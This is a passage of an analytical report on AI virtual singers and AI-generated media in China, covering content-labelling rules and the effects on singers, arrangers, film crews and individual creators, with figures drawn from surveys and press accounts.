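A general AI label tells listeners little about how a song was made, as the Chinese virtual singer Lynn (灵玥) shows. Her record label, Cheerful Music, says that human musicians write all her words and music, and that it trained her voice on several singers under paid licences. Her song "红" ("RED") has had more than 210 million plays, according to 京报网 (2026), in *青风音乐在伦敦 AI 峰会十周年*. The article is promotional, so its description of Lynn calls for some caution. If it is accurate, "RED" would carry the same "AI-generated"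 label as Yuri's "SURREAL", for which AI reportedly did all the composing, arranging and singing.

AI-Hua falls somewhere between them, with AI-generated pictures, a credited human songwriter and arrangers, and a voice of uncertain origin. The hidden label can't record this mixture because its values of 1, 2 and 3 show only how certain it is that AI was involved. A file gets a 1 whether AI made everything or only the voice.

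Doudou of VioletZero complained to Wen Wei Po that the "one-click" tag makes it hard for outsiders to judge the real value of such work. The newspaper adds that many listeners prejudge a song because they know it is an AI product. Her complaint is reasonable, since an AI label can lower listeners' ratings of some kinds of music, and Cheng Hailin's carefully researched songs get the same label as a song made with a single prompt.

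Labels also serve to inform listeners. Gou Bocheng, the lawyer Wen Wei Po interviewed, said publishers must label AI-generated audio so that the public doesn't wrongly believe a human artist took part. A short label works well for that purpose, because a person swiping through videos can understand "AI-generated" in under a second but won't stop to read a list of each person's contributions.

A simple label is also easier to enforce. A platform can look for traces of a song generator, but it can't tell from the audio whether a person wrote the lyrics or chose them from forty versions. Zhuang Hesen, the sound artist who spoke to 王, wants AI songs to be clearly marked but admits that they are technically difficult to identify. Detailed labels would depend even more on disclosure by makers, who usually benefit from emphasizing the human part.

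However, Gou's reasoning is weaker when a performance combines human and AI work. If a guide singer rapped AI-Hua's verses and software changed the tone, a human artist took part, and an "AI-generated" label alone would hide the singer's work. The singer would have more reason to object than the director, who is already credited.

The Chinese standard allows a more informative visible label. The label must include a word for AI and a word for generated or synthesized, but it can include other words too. Lynn's record company could write "AI-synthesized voice, words and music by people" and still comply. Wu Zhiqi could do the same for AI-Hua's pictures, though he would first have to disclose how his team made the voice. Many makers complain about the vaguer label but may still prefer it because it lets them avoid such disclosures.

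## What does an AI singer change for singers, producers and film crews?

When makers don't disclose how they used AI, it is also hard to tell whose work it replaced. For AI-Hua, the credits and Wu Zhiqi's interview partly show this. The table lists the main jobs on a conventional single with a filmed martial-arts video.

| Job | AI-Hua's project | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Songwriter and producer | Used | Wu Zhiqi has both credits |
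| Arrangers | Used | Credited |
| Vocal producer | Used | Credited |
| Mixer | Used | Credited |
| Singer in the studio | Unknown | The credits name no singer |
| Demo singer | Unknown | Demo singers often go uncredited |
| Session musicians | Unknown | The traditional instruments could be live, sampled or generated |
| Director | Used | Wu Zhiqi |
| Video editor | Unknown | Wu Zhiqi may have edited it himself |
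| Fight choreographer | Unknown | Wu Zhiqi planned the poses, perhaps with help |
| Singer on camera | Not used | AI-generated images |
| Stunt performers on camera | Not used | AI-generated images |
| Camera and lighting crew | Not used | AI-generated images |
| Set builders, costume and make-up | Not used | AI-generated images |

People still did several of the usual jobs on the song, but the video was made without almost everyone who would have worked on set. 央广网's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026), a report from China's national radio network, describes the shoot of a short costume drama with nearly 100 cast and crew and four cameras. Filming a three-minute music video could take far fewer people, but it would still need a lead actress who could perform fight scenes and someone to do the lighting.

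AI-Hua may not have put a film crew out of work, because she began as a test clip and Wu Zhiqi might never have found the money to film her. Warner could have spent its time and money on a human singer instead, but there is no public evidence that it turned one down. Wu told China Daily that he plans to add more AI-generated characters to her story, so future videos may not create acting jobs.

### The studio that stopped managing human singers

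The best-documented case of AI singers displacing people is a Beijing studio run by the producer Lu Xiaoxu, described in ABC News' *From stand-up to virtual singers, AI is reshaping entertainment in China* (2026), an Associated Press report from December. Lu began using AI in 2024 and has since moved the business from producing music to creating and managing virtual singers. He stopped using two of the studio's three recording rooms, laid off about half of his roughly 50 employees and reorganized the company into two main departments, AI visuals and AI music.

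The studio now manages a dozen or so virtual singers and groups, including a dark rock band with underworld-inspired make-up, a Tibetan woman who sings while herding sheep, and a rapper in a suit who complains about office life. If about 25 people remain at the studio, it has roughly two per act.

Lu also stopped managing human singers, which he described as "difficult to control and extremely energy-consuming." The singers probably weren't employees, so the layoffs may not include them. The Associated Press doesn't report which staff lost their jobs or whether the studio earns more than before. Lu's reason for dropping the singers was more about control than cost, which suggests that some managers would prefer virtual singers even if switching saved no money. He still spends a lot of time on the work, sleeping at the studio six nights a week to experiment with new tools.

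This evidence covers one studio and comes mainly from its owner. At Dream Maker, Warner's partner since June, a person plays each virtual character, so a virtual artist can also provide work for a performer. The effect on singers therefore depends heavily on how a company makes its virtual artists. Warner has promised safeguards for human talent but has not specified them.

### Demo singers and Wang Xuan's forecast

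A demo singer records a new song so that a record company or a star can decide whether to take it. Da Dong of Taihe Music told 王 that each demo used to cost from a few hundred to a few thousand yuan. An AI service charges a low monthly subscription, and the songwriter can change a line without booking a singer again.

Da Dong also warned that an AI demo may sound different from a human voice, so the star's finished recording may not match what everyone approved. This problem largely disappears when the song is for an AI singer, because the maker can use the same synthetic voice from first draft to release. A company like Lu's therefore has even less reason to hire a demo singer than one that works with human stars.

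Da Dong described prices but didn't say how many demo singers had lost work. Singers who lose demo work could lose more than the fees, because they can use it to meet songwriters and producers who might later hire them.

Wang Xuan of the Communication University of China predicted in Wen Wei Po on 5 December 2026 that AI won't replace "artists" but will ruthlessly replace some "singers", which she called a brutal reshuffle of the industry. She advised musicians to stop competing with AI on flawless singing and to rely on their own experience, cultural knowledge and control of musical structure.

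In an earlier interview, reported in *从"好歌难产"到"噪音过载"* (2026), Wang said AI can most easily replace background music for short videos, cheap game music and scores for short dramas. Buyers want this music quickly and cheaply, and it only has to be good enough. She expects experienced musicians to gain the most from AI because they can judge whether a melody is distinctive or a harmony is stale.

Her forecast is plausible but hard to test, because if AI replaces a singer, someone can always say afterwards that the singer wasn't really an artist. Da Dong's remarks to Wang also suggest that skill alone offers little protection. He thinks AI has hit heavy metal hard, because software can easily play the fast, precise guitar solos and drum parts that musicians spend years learning. Wang's advice may therefore apply to session guitarists as much as to singers.

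### Arrangers and the price of a song

There is more evidence about AI music in general than about AI singers, and most of it concerns people audiences never see. 钛媒体's *你单曲循环的歌，正在被300元的AI音乐挤出歌单* (November 2026) profiles Zhang Guangyi, who has arranged music for 15 years. He once arranged 22 songs in a month, including company songs and wedding commissions. His work has fallen by half over the past two years. One client asked why he still wanted 5,000 yuan when an AI arrangement cost 300 and came in ten versions.

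Zhang now uses AI to produce ten drafts, picks one and rewrites the details, such as the bass line and where the strings come in. He works three times as fast and charges 30 percent less, and says his profit is higher than two years ago. But half as many jobs at 70 percent of the price would bring in only 35 percent of his earlier revenue. He probably means profit per job, unless his costs used to be enormous. He has also started teaching, and half of his students are beginners who write songs with AI.

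A film company that recently hired Zhang allowed AI drafts but insisted on real instruments for all the key passages, so Zhang recorded more than ten string players. This fits Wang's forecast that cheap functional music will be the first work lost to AI, though one film score can't make up for the loss of dozens of wedding songs.

A Shandong musician identified as Xiao A described a similar fall in prices in Qilu Evening News's *业内称AI抢了很多音乐人饭碗* (2026). An online song normally costs several thousand yuan or more to produce, but some people generate dozens a day with AI and sell them as original work for a few hundred yuan, or even a few dozen yuan. Xiao A said that AI had already taken many musicians' jobs. The newspaper doesn't give a number, and neither account mentions competition from a virtual singer.

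Many musicians already earned little from music. *Musicians at work in the platform and AI era* (de Rijk and Prey, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 1,198 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea. In the previous year, 26 percent had earned nothing from music, another 29 percent had earned less than €1,000, and only 8 percent had earned more than €30,000. The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media advertising and local networks, so they don't necessarily represent all musicians, and none were in China.

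The survey took place ten months before AI-Hua's debut and measured income only once, so it can't show how AI affected earnings. It does suggest that major-label singers have the most to lose when a major label signs an AI singer. Fewer than 10 percent of respondents had a record contract, and those with a major company had a median income of €30,000 to €50,000. Signing AI-Hua instead of a person leaves one fewer of these rare, better-paid positions. The cheap songs that Xiao A described affect a much larger group of people who earn less.

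A second survey looks more reassuring, but its sample is a serious weakness. Water & Music's *Tools, not tricks* (2026) asked 1,525 musicians how they used AI, partly to test the belief that AI was devastating livelihoods. Water & Music ran the survey for Moises, which sells AI tools to musicians, and recruited about 80 percent of respondents through that company. People who use such tools are likely to view AI more favourably, and the survey probably missed people who had given up music.

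### What happened to film crews in Hengdian

Better figures for the kinds of workers that AI-Hua's video did without come from Hengdian, a town in Zhejiang province with China's largest film studios. They mostly cover micro-dramas, series with very short episodes that people watch on their phones. These shoots employ actors, make-up artists, and camera and lighting crews, as a filmed martial-arts video would. The figures don't count music-video crews separately.

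Caixin Weekly's *横店人聚散* (2026) reports, using the Hengdian studios' own data, that the number of micro-drama crews filming there each week fell from nearly 60 in October 2025 to about 20 a year later. It says the drop began after the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026. Yicai's *AI冲击下的横店* (2026) reports that Hengdian received 4,016 new crews in 2025 and 1,499 in the first five months of 2026, which it describes as a fall of at least half from the same months of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the monthly averages, which were about 335 new crews in 2025 and about 300 in the first five months of 2026.

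AI dramas accounted for more than 95 percent of the roughly 128,000 micro-dramas released in China in the first quarter of 2026. About 6,000 were still live action. Huxiu's *郑州与横店之间* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at about 40,000, or an average of 10,000 a quarter. If the two counts are comparable and nearly all the 2025 dramas were filmed, live-action output had fallen by about 40 percent. Most of the AI dramas were additional productions that nobody would have filmed.

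Pay has fallen along with the number of shoots. Jiang Yichen, who directs micro-dramas, told Yicai that he earned 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day in 2025 and 2,000 to 3,000 in 2026. Featured extras, who have small speaking or visible parts, went from as much as 600 yuan a day to 300, according to 央广网. By July, pay had shrunk by more than half for leading actors and by more than 80 percent on average for mid-tier ones, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, cited in *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026).

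Huxiu found that some actors' daily pay fell from 1,500 yuan to 800, and that they worked only four or five days a month between March and May. Five days at the new rate would bring in 4,000 yuan a month.

The same article describes Deyu, a Hengdian production company that made more than 400 live-action dramas in 2025 and has since cut its staff from over 200 to about 30. Editors can move to AI production fairly easily because they already choose and assemble shots. Camera and lighting teams that tried it withdrew because they worked too slowly. But Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes former cinematographers, animators and effects artists who help build AI systems for making dramas. As the title suggests, such systems could leave very few jobs for their former colleagues.

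The decline has other causes besides AI. Streaming platforms cut what they paid for live-action dramas, and one reduced its payment for a popular series from at least 1 million yuan to 400,000–600,000. Filming costs had also risen sharply during the boom. Zhang Xiaoming, an actor who runs a photo studio in Hengdian, told Caixin Weekly that 2025 had been an abnormal year with too many shoots. But these causes overlap with AI, because a platform with plenty of cheap AI dramas has less reason to pay for filmed ones.

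In June, 央广网 reported that live-action filming was gradually recovering. Several companies had found that AI dramas cost more than expected because they had to generate each shot repeatedly, and had gone back to filming 90 percent of their new material. Caixin's October figure suggests that any recovery was small or short-lived. In November, China's broadcasting regulator again promised to support live-action micro-dramas (Jiang, 2026, *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*).

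Some actors have sold the permanent rights to their faces for between 100 and 1,500 yuan to companies building libraries of digital humans. A featured extra's reduced daily pay is three times the lower figure. Others have found work in theme parks, which still need performers who can appear in person, as AI-Hua can't. Luo Xinyuan, a 21-year-old who came to Hengdian to act in short dramas, has played Huang Rong, a famous wuxia heroine, for park visitors.

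AI's role in job losses in American creative industries is also uncertain. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, finds that these industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including about 50,000 in the latest year. The latest losses were therefore close to the annual average, even though AI tools had improved enormously. Politano considers AI's share extremely difficult to prove, partly because media companies keep quiet about using it to avoid a public backlash and protect their copyrights.

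### What individual creators gain

Wu Zhiqi told China Daily that AI doesn't replace creators but forces them to learn more, including storytelling, editing, rhythm and pacing. His own project supports this, since he trained as a graphic designer and ended up planning a martial-arts film. But he needed so many skills partly because he was doing work that a film company would have divided among several people, so AI can broaden one creator's job and still reduce the total number of jobs.

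Jin Yu, a 31-year-old in Beijing, used AI to return to a career he had left. He had performed stand-up comedy for three years while running two coffee shops, then became too shy to face audiences of hundreds. According to ABC News, he now writes jokes for Bridget, a young woman with a bob haircut whom he created as a still picture two years ago and later animated with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. His most popular video has had 13 million views.

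Like Xania Monet's creator, Jin writes the words and leaves the performing to AI. He asked AI to write jokes, but they weren't good. His stage experience helps him notice when Bridget stresses the wrong word or pauses for too long. No comedian lost a job when he created her, although she competes with human comedians for viewers' time.

AI has also let small groups make films they couldn't have afforded to shoot. Qin Wenshan, a former railway safety officer in Suzhou, made the animated science-fiction short *PandaPawz* with a small team in 28 days for about 30,000 yuan. He told Xinhua that "one person can do the work of an entire department" (*One keystroke, a new career*, 2026). Three people in their twenties made *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery series whose first three episodes each got more than a million likes. One of them, Hu Hai, said live action had been too expensive for small teams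 (*AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*, Li and Li, 2026).

Newcomers to music can also earn money, but usually not much. Xu Jing, a 21-year-old who works in a small-town print shop and can't sing in tune, paid 3,980 yuan for an online course in making songs with AI. Her first six songs earned 47.2 yuan in two months, 钛媒体 reports. She later won a 3,000-yuan commission for a marriage-proposal song after adding details about the couple's life. She now has more than 40 songs online, which bring in a few hundred yuan a month, and she occasionally gets commissions of up to 6,000 yuan.

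The most obvious benefit for a musician without a budget is being able to have a video. Li Qiangjun of iFlytek Music told Wen Wei Po that AI had greatly reduced the cost of music videos and would help virtual singers develop fuller characters. But when everyone can get cheap videos, they soon become an expense that musicians can't avoid, as Cheng Hailin has found.
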